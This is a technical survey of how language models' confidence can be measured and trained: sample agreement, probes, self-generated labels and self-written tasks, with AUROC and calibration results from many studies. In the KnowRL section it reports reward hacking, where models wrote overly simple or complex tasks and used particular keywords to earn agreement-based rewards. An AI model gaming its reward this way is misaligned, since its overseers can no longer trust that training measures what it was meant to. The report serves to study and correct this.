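*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for sampling. It audits the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. The model's stated confidence was about 99% almost regardless of the question. Stated confidence, hedging words and reply length all did badly on trivia, with AUROCs of at most 0.56, and the best of them reached 0.68 on school mathematics. Agreement among five samples reached 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. It was the only signal that worked well on both tasks, but it requires generating five answers.

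The researchers then made the model abstain when its samples disagreed. On 103 trivia questions, it had originally given 59 wrong answers, all with high confidence. With this rule, it answered 29 questions and got 5 wrong, so about 8% of the errors remained. Right answers also fell, from 44 to 24. On 76 questions with false premises, confident made-up answers fell from 57 to 2.

This is consistent with Tan and colleagues. A small model lacks many facts, and its guesses at them tend to vary. Checking whether its answers agree can catch these errors, which may be most of the errors it makes.

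### What share of errors is repeated?

A published AUROC for agreement limits how many errors a model can have repeated. An error that appears in every sample has the highest possible agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it, which counts as half. If a share r of the errors is unanimous, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − r / 2, and so r ≤ 2 × (1 − AUROC)

In the hundred-question example, r was 15 / 40, which gives the AUROC of 0.81 found earlier. For Apple's model, an AUROC of 0.75 means that at most half of the trivia errors were unanimous. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, the limit is between 9% and 16% of errors.

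Other studies allow a more direct count. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, many from professional exams, and on altered versions with reordered options, translated text or added irrelevant details. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and about 47% were identical across all versions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) drew three extra samples for each of 99 TriviaQA questions.

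| Model and questions | What counts as repeated | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, trivia (Pandey and colleagues) | Passes an agreement test over five samples | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, trivia (Meyer and colleagues) | Three extra samples all match | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Flash, trivia (Meyer and colleagues) | Three extra samples all match | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, GPQA (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 samples match | 46% |
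| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance (Zhang and colleagues) | Same answer to every version of the question | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA (Ding) | At least 80% of 50 samples match | 71% |

The rows use different tests, so small differences between them mean little, but the share seems higher for stronger models, which fits the trend with size. The share also depends on the type of question. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, so two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. In open-ended mathematics, a mistake can produce almost any answer, so matches by chance are much rarer.

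Agreement can still be useful when the repeated share is high. In the financial test, 34% of the answers with low consistency were wrong. Removing them would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% while keeping 90% of the answers. But most of the errors would remain, and raising the threshold hardly helped because most of the remaining errors were perfectly consistent.

A strong model may sometimes be able to report doubt about an answer that it gives every time. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5, about the same as for Apple's far smaller model, while stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. DeepSeek Flash made five scattered errors and four repeated ones. Even if its confidence separated the scattered errors perfectly from its right answers, it must also have ranked right answers above the repeated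 errors at least about 90% of the time to reach 0.96. Nine errors are far too few to confirm that strong models can do this.

### Why do models repeat errors?

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training as possible causes, but leave the question open. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a related cause in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small models on invented biographies in which a person's surname often determined other details, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. As the link got stronger, token probabilities, entropy and probes became worse at detecting wrong answers, and models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

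Larger models, including GPT-5, showed a similar pattern on SimpleQA. They gave more consistent answers when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

A well-calibrated model can still repeat errors confidently. If 90% of people with a certain surname come from one country, a model that knows only the surname should give that country a probability of 0.9. Its most likely answer will be wrong for one person in ten, and its samples will look the same for that person as for the other nine.

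*The Alignment Paradox* suggests that chat training makes confident errors more common because preference training rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between a preferred reply and a rejected one, however wide the gap already is. When the researchers capped the gap, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer confident errors than with the usual method after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, since Tülu 3's confident errors had quadrupled before that stage.

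Training may simply make a model more consistent about everything. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to known medical mistakes, even after allowing for their medical knowledge. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it.

Some repeated errors are actually faults in the answer key. DeepSeek Flash at first seemed to have made 14 errors on 100 questions, but Meyer and colleagues found that four of those answers were right and dropped a fifth question, about the origin of French fries, as disputed. A right answer that the key marks as wrong looks exactly like a confident, repeated error, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

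### Can anything detect repeated errors?

Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on two sets of answers, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were all scattered errors in one set and all repeated errors in the other. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Scattered errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
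| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy collapses here almost by definition, because the researchers picked these errors for their lack of variation. A probe trained on the same kind of question still reaches 0.79, so the hidden states behind repeated errors and right answers differ somewhat. The probe may partly be recognising hard questions, and the comparison can't rule this out because it includes no predictor that uses only the question.

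The last row is the cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe estimates from the second model's hidden states whether the answer is wrong. The final score combines the two probes:

score = (1 − λ) × s(first model) + λ × s(second model)

The researchers chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, on separate validation questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Much of the benefit may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the best λ was 1, so the score did not use the smaller model's hidden states. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little, raising the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. Both probes are trained with an answer key, so the method needs outside labels as well as an outside model.

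Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to different models rarely repeating the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But the Llama model is five times as large and may have answered many of those questions correctly. Two models can also lack the same fact and give different wrong answers, so this figure can be consistent with the large overlap in missing facts that Aijaz and colleagues found.

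Stronger models seem to share more errors. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many repeated errors as they would if their errors were independent. In a small check, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Claude models. On questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from their preferences for certain answer letters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

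Choosing a second model from another developer may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge fixed claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula predicts that this reduces the share both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to 6.8%. The measured reduction from mixing families was smaller, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe the share rose slightly. A checker's accuracy therefore seems to matter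 more than its family.

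## Can a model's own answers serve as labels for its confidence?

Repeated errors limit what any signal from the model can reveal, but many errors still come with low token probability or disagreement among samples. Several research teams have turned these signals into labels for existing questions, such as "unknown" or "70% confident", and used them to train a model or to fit a small predictor of its accuracy. These labels can work nearly as well as labels from an answer key. But some methods that look self-supervised rely on outside answers at some step.

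### Refusals learned from token probabilities

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, trained Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to decline questions. In their method, CoKE, the model answers TriviaQA questions by greedy decoding, and the dataset's own answers are not used. The lowest token probability in each answer serves as the model's confidence. The researchers label the 10% of questions with the lowest confidence unknown and the 20% with the highest confidence known. They drop the remaining 70%, which leaves about 23,000 examples.

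Each question appears in three forms. One prompt asks whether the model knows the answer, another simply asks the question, and the third shows the model its answer and asks whether it is sure. The model learns to admit ignorance on the unknown questions and to stand by its answers on the known ones. An extra term in the training loss penalises it for treating the three forms differently:

L = Σ (P(yᵢ | xᵢ) − P(yⱼ | xⱼ))²

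Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two forms of the same question, and yᵢ and yⱼ are replies that amount to the same verdict.

Chen and colleagues divided new test questions by whether the original model had answered them correctly. Their score averages two percentages: the share of the first group that the trained model still gets right, and the share of the second group that it declines to answer or now gets right. The original model scores 50. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The training did not use Natural Questions or PopQA, another set of factual questions.

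| Method | Use of an answer key | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on the lowest token probability | To choose the cutoff | 74.0 | 62.4 | 73.5 |
| CoKE | None | 75.0 | 70.1 | 77.0 |
| Refusal training with an answer key | For every label | 79.4 | 66.6 | 73.2 |

Training with the answer key worked better on TriviaQA, but CoKE, which takes its labels from the model's own probabilities, did better on the two unfamiliar sets, Natural Questions and PopQA. CoKE compared less favorably on the larger model, where it trailed by 9 points on TriviaQA, tied on Natural Questions and led by 3 points on PopQA. Labels from the model's own probabilities seem to carry over to new questions at least as well as labels from an answer key.

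The refusals replaced some correct answers as well as wrong ones. Before training, the smaller model got 45% of the TriviaQA questions right and 55% wrong. After training, it got about 34% right and at least 14% wrong, so it lost about a quarter of its right answers and up to three quarters of its errors.

The remaining errors probably include many that the model makes confidently, since CoKE, like the method of Asaria and colleagues, trains the model to repeat its confident errors. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that their evaluation neglects a model's false beliefs.

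### How can a student do better than its labels?

CoKE learned from labels based on token probability, yet it beat a cutoff on the same signal by 1 to 8 points. The training contained no new facts, but a model that learns from thousands of labels can average out any accidental errors in them.

Suppose a model knows when famous bridges opened but not when small-town bridges did. Token probability correctly labels 80% of each kind of question as known or unknown, and mislabels the rest for accidental reasons, such as an unusual spelling. A student that memorised every label would be right 80% of the time. A student that learned only the general pattern, that famous bridges are mostly known and small-town bridges mostly unknown, would label every question correctly, though it still wouldn't know when any small-town bridge opened.

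Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. If the training text contained a list of wrong opening dates for one region's bridges, the model would give those dates confidently, and most questions about those bridges would be labeled "known". Training the student on more questions of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong pattern.

CoKE's student learned something beyond its labels. Among questions with similar token probabilities, it declined more often on those the original model had got wrong. But the cutoff was probably too strict for Natural Questions, where it kept only 33% of the right answers while catching 91% of the errors, and this may explain part of CoKE's lead over it. The score doesn't show how much of that lead comes from better separating questions the model can answer from those it can't, and how much from declining at a better rate.

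### Two answers per question

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this averaging. Measuring agreement usually takes many samples per question, but its method, BASC, needs only two.

Let S be the chance that a fresh sample matches the model's first answer. Let B be 1 if the second sample does match and 0 if it doesn't. If the model first answers 1931 to the question about the bridge, S is 0.6, but B can only be 0 or 1, so it is a very crude estimate for that one question. Now take many answers with the same value of some score U, such as token probability. On average,

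E[B | U] = E[S | U]

If 62 out of 100 answers with a token probability near 0.7 have a matching second answer, the average agreement for such answers is about 62%. BASC uses isotonic regression to fit a curve from U to B that never slopes downward. After that, the model needs to generate only one answer to each new question.

The score can also come from a small predictor trained on the hidden state to predict whether a second answer will match the first. Neither method changes the language model's weights. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. Each combination used 400 questions for fitting and 600 for testing.

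| Source of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, corrected by agreement | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
| Predictor trained on agreement, two answers per question | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| The same two steps with an answer key | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |

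In mathematics, agreement was nearly as good a source of labels as the answer key. On factual questions it left much more error. Let C be the reported confidence, and let Z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error at confidence C. The first term on the right measures how far the confidence is from the actual rate of agreement, and Zollo and colleagues prove that its average shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows. The second term measures how far agreement is from correctness, and adding unlabelled questions doesn't reduce it. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the model was right on 80% of those where its samples all agreed, so the second term there is 0.2.

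The fitted curve can also fail on unfamiliar material. When the fitting and test questions came from different mathematics datasets, correcting token probability by agreement raised the ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The hidden-state predictor had a lower ECE, 0.095.

### Doubts that appear only when the model rates alternatives

Agreement depends on the answers a model gives, but its confidence in the answers it doesn't give can also be informative. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) starts from the observation that models often accept several incompatible claims. A model that has no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, since merely including a claim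 in the prompt makes the model more confident in it.

Their method, DINCO, has the model write plausible alternatives to its answer, known as distractors, and rate each one in a separate prompt. It then divides the confidence f in the original answer a by the total:

confidence = f(a) / max(1, f(a) + Σ w(d) × f(d))

The sum runs over the distractors d. A language-inference model sets the weight w(d), which is low for a distractor that repeats another or doesn't contradict the original answer. If a model gives 0.8 to 1931, 0.7 to 1928 and 0.5 to 1934, the total is 2.0 and its confidence in 1931 drops to 0.4. The final score is the average of this adjusted confidence and the share of samples that match the answer.

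DINCO needs no training and only about ten calls to the model per question. On TriviaQA, it gave Qwen3-8B an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.240 and 0.817 for P(True) alone and 0.236 and 0.785 for agreement among ten samples. Using 100 samples barely improved the scores for agreement. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, DINCO lowered the ECE from 0.547 with P(True) to 0.089, but plain token probability had a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO, 0.800 against 0.786.

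This check could expose some of the repeated errors that sampling misses. A model may answer 1931 ten times out of ten and still accept 1928 when someone proposes it. But if it rejects every year except 1931, the total stays at or below 1 and the division changes nothing. Wang and Stengel-Eskin expected misconceptions to look like right answers on this measure. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong, but many right answers also had totals above 1.

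### Training stated confidence on self-checks

Hedna and colleagues use the same idea to produce training labels. Their method, SECL, updates a small model while it works through a stream of 2,000 questions, 500 each from school mathematics, MMLU, school science and TruthfulQA. For a question chosen for training, the steps are:

1. The model answers and states its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. A frozen copy of the original model computes P(True) for the answer and for several alternatives.
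3. The target is the answer's share of the total, where P(x) is P(True) for candidate x and τ is a temperature setting: t = P(a)^(1/τ) / Σ P(x)^(1/τ).
4. If the target and the stated confidence are more than one step apart, a small update moves the confidence towards the target, aiming for a change of at most 0.075.

The paper gives two versions of the formula in step 3. The one used here comes from the appendix and fits the range of confidences the paper reports. To save computing, SECL trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the entropy of the model's outputs suggests that the type of question has changed. It trained on 6% to 26% of the stream.

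| Model | ECE: before | ECE: self-check | ECE: after | AUROC: before | AUROC: self-check | AUROC: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The ECE fell by 56% to 78%, to below that of the self-check that supplied the labels. Hedna and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalised beyond its training signal. However, the AUROC ended below the self-check's in all four models, and below its own starting point in three. This suggests instead that the models learned roughly how confident to be about each type of question, and much less about which answers were wrong. Averaging over questions removed noise from the labels, along with most of what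 distinguished one question from another.

The clearest example is TruthfulQA, where Llama 3.2 3B's ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.068. The self-check separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, but the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

A comparison with a constant supports the same conclusion. If a model's accuracy is a and it states a confidence of a every time, its Brier score is a × (1 − a). For the four models in the table's order, this score is 0.244, 0.229, 0.250 and 0.222. SECL's scores were 0.241, 0.222, 0.254 and 0.251, so a constant would have done better for the last two models. Setting that constant requires an answer key, so getting this close without labels is an achievement. But someone who wants to know which answers to trust would do better to run the self-check on every question.

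SECL also depends on outside answers in two ways. First, on the three multiple-choice datasets, the alternatives in step 2 are the question's original options, which include the correct answer. Second, each model uses the temperature τ that had the lowest ECE in the paper's comparison, and computing ECE requires an answer key. For Llama 3.2 3B, the self-check's ECE was 0.065 at τ = 0.7 but 0.169 at τ = 1.5, no better than the untrained model. Still, using τ = 1 throughout would have given a lower ECE than stated confidence for all four models.

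Without an answer key, it is also hard to tell whether the method suits a given model. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the self-check was worse calibrated than the model's stated confidence at every temperature tried, so SECL had no better signal to train on. Phi 3.5 Mini improved on 2,000 questions, but on a stream of 4,000 its ECE ended at 0.259, compared with 0.192 without training.

Calibration depends heavily on which signal supplies the labels. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-check with agreement among ten samples, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE rose to 0.432. They attribute this to the model inheriting the overconfidence of its labels. That can't fully explain the rise, because agreement by itself had an ECE of only 0.093, well below the untrained model's 0.170. Something in the training must also have made calibration worse.

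### A self-derived label that needed the answers

Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a single percentage, using the information in ten of its own sampled answers. Before training, the model's stated confidence was nearly useless. Cacioli preregistered the plan, including which results would end the project.

The model answered 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. The number of correct answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example contained the question, the model's most common answer and the target. The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

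This filter ruined the experiment by removing 893 questions, including all 729 that the model had never answered correctly. Of the 1,107 that remained, 87% had the maximum confidence target of 95%. A model can fit such data well by writing a high number every time, and Gemma did so. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. These results met the registered plan's criterion for stopping.

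Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice at writing percentages. But the model now used almost only two confidence values. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77% were right, so both values were too extreme by 17 or 18 points. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. The result comes from a single run of one small model and needs replication.

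The two values probably come from the training data, since the model had been right either every time or never on 85% of the questions. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with reasoning models, where 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. They drew an equal number of examples for each target value so that training would cover the whole scale.

Cacioli's targets depend on TriviaQA's answer key, which was needed to count the model's correct answers, even though the paper describes the targets as "derived from the model's own sampling distribution, not from an external correctness oracle". If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's target was 5%, whereas a target based on agreement would have been 95%. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict its own success rate from examples labelled with an answer key, but it does not show how well targets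 based on agreement would have worked.

The answer key is also why the paper's ten-sample signal reaches an AUROC of 0.999. If the last ten answers to a question were all correct, the next one almost certainly will be too. On trivia, agreement among answers that haven't been checked against a key is a much weaker signal.

### Documents in place of an answer key

In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues, 2024), the model labels questions as unknown to learn better answers to them. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Three open base models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters first learned the question format, mostly from their own answers and partly from GPT-3.5's.

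The model then answered each question ten times with the relevant passage in the prompt and ten times without it. A language-inference model estimated the chance that each answer given without the passage contradicted the most likely answer given with it. If these chances averaged above 0.5, the question counted as unknown. In one case, the model named "Criminal" as an album's lead single from memory, but gave the right answer, "Shameika", when given the article. Preference training then taught the model to favour the answer it gave with the passage.

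Sorting the questions helped preserve the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on general benchmarks. Its accuracy stayed at 53.3% when it trained on only 2,379 of the questions, but fell to 50.9% when it trained on all 5,780.

GPT-4 compared how the 7-billion-parameter model answered 200 questions before and after the preference training. It rated the new answers better in 40% of the comparisons and worse in 10%. The questions were about articles not used in that training, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. It may have become better at recalling facts or more careful in stating them.

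Yeo and colleagues also tried the method without the Wikipedia passages, so the model learned to favour whichever of its samples contradicted the others least. The 7-billion-parameter model won 25% of its comparisons and lost 23%, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost slightly more often than it won. Only the smallest model still gained clearly, so most of the benefit for the larger two came from the Wikipedia passages.

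### What came from outside

All six methods use questions that the model didn't write. They differ more in where the labels come from.

| Method | Answers | Labels | Other outside ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoKE (Chen and colleagues) | The model's | Its token probabilities | None |
| BASC (Zollo and colleagues) | The model's | Matches between its answers | A language-inference model to compare worded answers |
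| DINCO (Wang and Stengel-Eskin) | The model's | None, as there is no training | A language-inference model |
| SECL (Hedna and colleagues) | The model's | Its P(True) | Answer options on three of four datasets, and a key to set the temperature |
| Confidence training (Cacioli) | The model's | Counts of correct samples | An answer key for every label |
| Knowledge detection (Yeo and colleagues) | Mostly the model's, some from GPT-3.5 | Contradictions with its document-based answers | Wikipedia passages and a language-inference model |

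Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument for this kind of training in *Position*. They want developers to train models on the relations between their outputs as well as on single outputs. They define a consistency function φ that scores a set of related questions and answers, for example giving 0 when two answers are compatible and −1 when they contradict each other. Such a function often needs no answer key, and they argue that judging whether two replies are consistent is easier than writing consistent ones.

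Their account of calibration makes an exception. There the function compares a model's stated chance of success, q, with its record over N answers:

φ = score(q, (1 / N) × Σ aᵢ)

Each aᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Pres and colleagues concede that these values "cannot be computed by the LM itself" and need an external source of truth. BASC in effect replaces aᵢ with a check the model can compute: whether the answer matches another of its answers.

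Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. CoKE's results suggest that consistency and self-knowledge are only loosely connected. Without the loss term that encourages consistency across its three prompts, the share of TriviaQA questions on which the model gave consistent verdicts fell from 85% to 42%, but its self-knowledge score barely changed, from 75.0 to 75.6. On PopQA, the term improved the self-knowledge score by about 2 points.

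### Labels go stale

A label such as "right three times in ten" describes the model that produced the ten samples. Training on the label changes the model, so the label may no longer be accurate. After fine-tuning, the model might give the bridge's correct opening year five times in ten, or never.

Cacioli's exploratory model got 49.7% of the 1,000 trivia test questions right, down from 57.2%, so at least 75 answers must have changed from right to wrong. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, possibly because the training had also changed the format of the replies. Learning from false answers can't be the main reason for the loss on trivia, because the failed run trained only on correct answers and its accuracy fell just as much.

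An improvement in confidence is also harder to interpret when the answers change. Cacioli points out that the model may have become better at judging its answers, or may have shifted towards answers that are easier to judge. One proposed remedy is to train the model to repeat its original answer word for word and only add a confidence level.

Some methods try to keep the answers stable. Chen and colleagues updated only the attention weights, because earlier research suggested that models store facts mainly in other layers. SECL changes about 0.01% to 0.02% of a model's weights, and overall accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point. Its frozen copy also keeps the changing model from corrupting its own labels, but the copy's judgements become less relevant if the model's answers drift from the originals.

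In Yeo and colleagues' method, labels become outdated when the training succeeds, because the model has learned to answer questions that were labeled unknown. A second round would need fresh samples and new labels, but they ran only one.

BASC largely avoids the problem because its predictor is separate from the language model and doesn't change the model's answers. The predictor goes out of date only when the developer changes the model. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, fitting a new predictor required two answers to each of 400 questions.

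## Can a model learn its limits from questions it invents?

The training methods described so far mostly use questions that people or other models wrote. A model that invents its own questions has an unlimited supply, and sometimes it can label them correctly without an answer key. For example, if it changes the year in a question about who governed Texas in 2003 to 2033, it can label the new question unanswerable.

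### Turning answerable questions into unanswerable ones

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, used this idea to train two open models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2. They wrote 20 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions by hand, five for each of four defects: missing information, a future event, a false assumption and an ambiguity. One pair changes the boiling point of water to the boiling point of wood. They also collected 5,568 items with known answers from existing datasets. The training has four steps:

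1. The model rewrites the existing items so that they have a given defect, with the handwritten pairs as examples.
2. The prompt names the defect and shows the original question, and the model explains why the new question has no definite answer.
3. The model scores, from 0 to 100, how much the new question and reply differ from the original question and answer. The researchers discard pairs that score 80 or less.
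4. The model trains on the remaining questions and replies, this time without being told about the defect.

The researchers ran this cycle three times, with 3,000 to 5,500 training examples per round. The gains shrank each round, probably because the original questions stayed the same.

The method works because the model has more information when it writes a training reply than when a user asks the question. One rewritten question asks what a cashier means by saying there is "no charge" for a battery. Without help, the model discussed only the price. When told in the prompt that the question was ambiguous, it also mentioned that the battery might be flat. Human raters gave assisted replies an average of 1.88 out of 2 for honesty, compared with 0.84 for unassisted ones.

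The filter in step 3 also avoids relying on a skill the model lacks. Deng and colleagues reasoned that a model that can't tell whether a question has an answer would judge its own training data poorly, but could still compare two texts. When they had the model filter the data by rating the quality of its replies instead, it barely improved at detecting unanswerable questions, and Vicuna sometimes got worse.

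The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. QnotA and KUQP contain the same four kinds of defect as the training data. SelfAware, the older test, also includes questions of taste and philosophy.

| Model | QnotA | KUQP | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before training | 0.547 | 0.716 | 0.193 |
| Vicuna, after training | 0.679 | 0.792 | 0.626 |
| Llama 2, before training | 0.430 | 0.330 | 0.230 |
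| Llama 2, after training | 0.626 | 0.736 | 0.759 |

On SelfAware, both trained models scored clearly above 0.47, the score for calling every question unanswerable. Although the training set contained only unanswerable questions, training didn't seem to make the models treat answerable questions as unanswerable. GPT-4 compared replies to answerable questions from before and after training and preferred each about half the time.

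The models were less good at saying what was wrong with a question. Vicuna's F1 score for naming the defect rose from 0.08 to 0.44 on QnotA, and Llama 2's from 0.31 to 0.40.

All of this concerns questions that nobody can answer. Deng and colleagues count a question as known if it has a definite answer, even if the model being trained doesn't know it. Llama 2's score on SelfAware is about the same as GPT-4's in 2023, although the prompts and scoring differed. Llama 2 can't have reached that score by recognising which answers it lacks, because declining a question that people can answer counts as a mistake on SelfAware.

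Rewriting questions can't easily produce labels for facts the model doesn't know. Replacing the governor of Texas with the mayor of a small Texan town would probably produce a question the model can't answer, but this isn't guaranteed. The model would have to try the question, then use either an answer key or one of its own signals of uncertainty to judge whether it knew the answer.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) has a similar aim, training models to decline a question and then clarify what is wrong with it. On SelfAware it reports only the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

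### Eight verdicts on every task

Kale and Dhami go further with KnowRL, which they published in October 2025. The model writes the tasks, decides which ones it can do, and supplies its own rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both chat models, for 30 iterations. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The model sees three example tasks and writes new ones that it is confident it can do. Repeating the prompt 10 to 15 times gives about 50 to 60 tasks.
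2. The model judges each task eight times, reasoning before it answers "feasible" or "infeasible".
3. The reward for the task is the share of the eight verdicts that match the majority.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely.
5. The model repeats the process with tasks that it is confident it can't do.

If yᵢ is the i-th verdict on task x, the reward is

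r(x) = (1 / 8) × Σ 1[yᵢ = majority verdict]

where 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A task with six "feasible" verdicts and two "infeasible" ones earns 0.75. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the reward never falls below 0.5, and a model that chose its verdicts by flipping a coin would average about 0.64.

The example tasks come from a seed set of 50 feasible and 50 infeasible tasks, also written by the model. Graduate students checked the model's solutions to the feasible ones, and the researchers checked its explanations of why it couldn't do the others. Later iterations also use tasks with high agreement from earlier iterations as examples. The abstract says that the method uses "no external supervision", which is true of the rewards but not of the seed set.

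During spot checks, Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had begun to write overly simple or overly complex tasks, and to use certain keywords, because these produced more agreement. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They added three filters:

- A test of word overlap removes tasks that are too similar to earlier ones.
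- A keyword filter removes tasks that mention things like images, video or training a model, which are obviously beyond a text-only system.
- A perplexity limit removes tasks whose text the original model finds very improbable, to keep out garbled instructions.

These filters keep the tasks varied and readable, but they don't test whether the majority verdict is right.

### What improved

Kale and Dhami tested the models every five iterations. In the self-written test, which follows *Line of Duty*, each model wrote 250 feasible and 250 infeasible tasks and then had to classify them in the same way. The other test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions drawn from SelfAware.

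| Iteration | Llama, self-written (%) | Qwen, self-written (%) | Llama, SelfAware F1 | Qwen, SelfAware F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 39.2 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| 5 | 36.8 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 58.7 | 65.9 |
| 15 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 61.8 | 67.2 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| 25 | 43.1 | 48.0 | 63.1 | 68.2 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1. These percentages are relative to the starting scores. In percentage points, Llama gained 9.4 on the self-written test and 7.0 on SelfAware, while Qwen gained 9.1 and 6.1.

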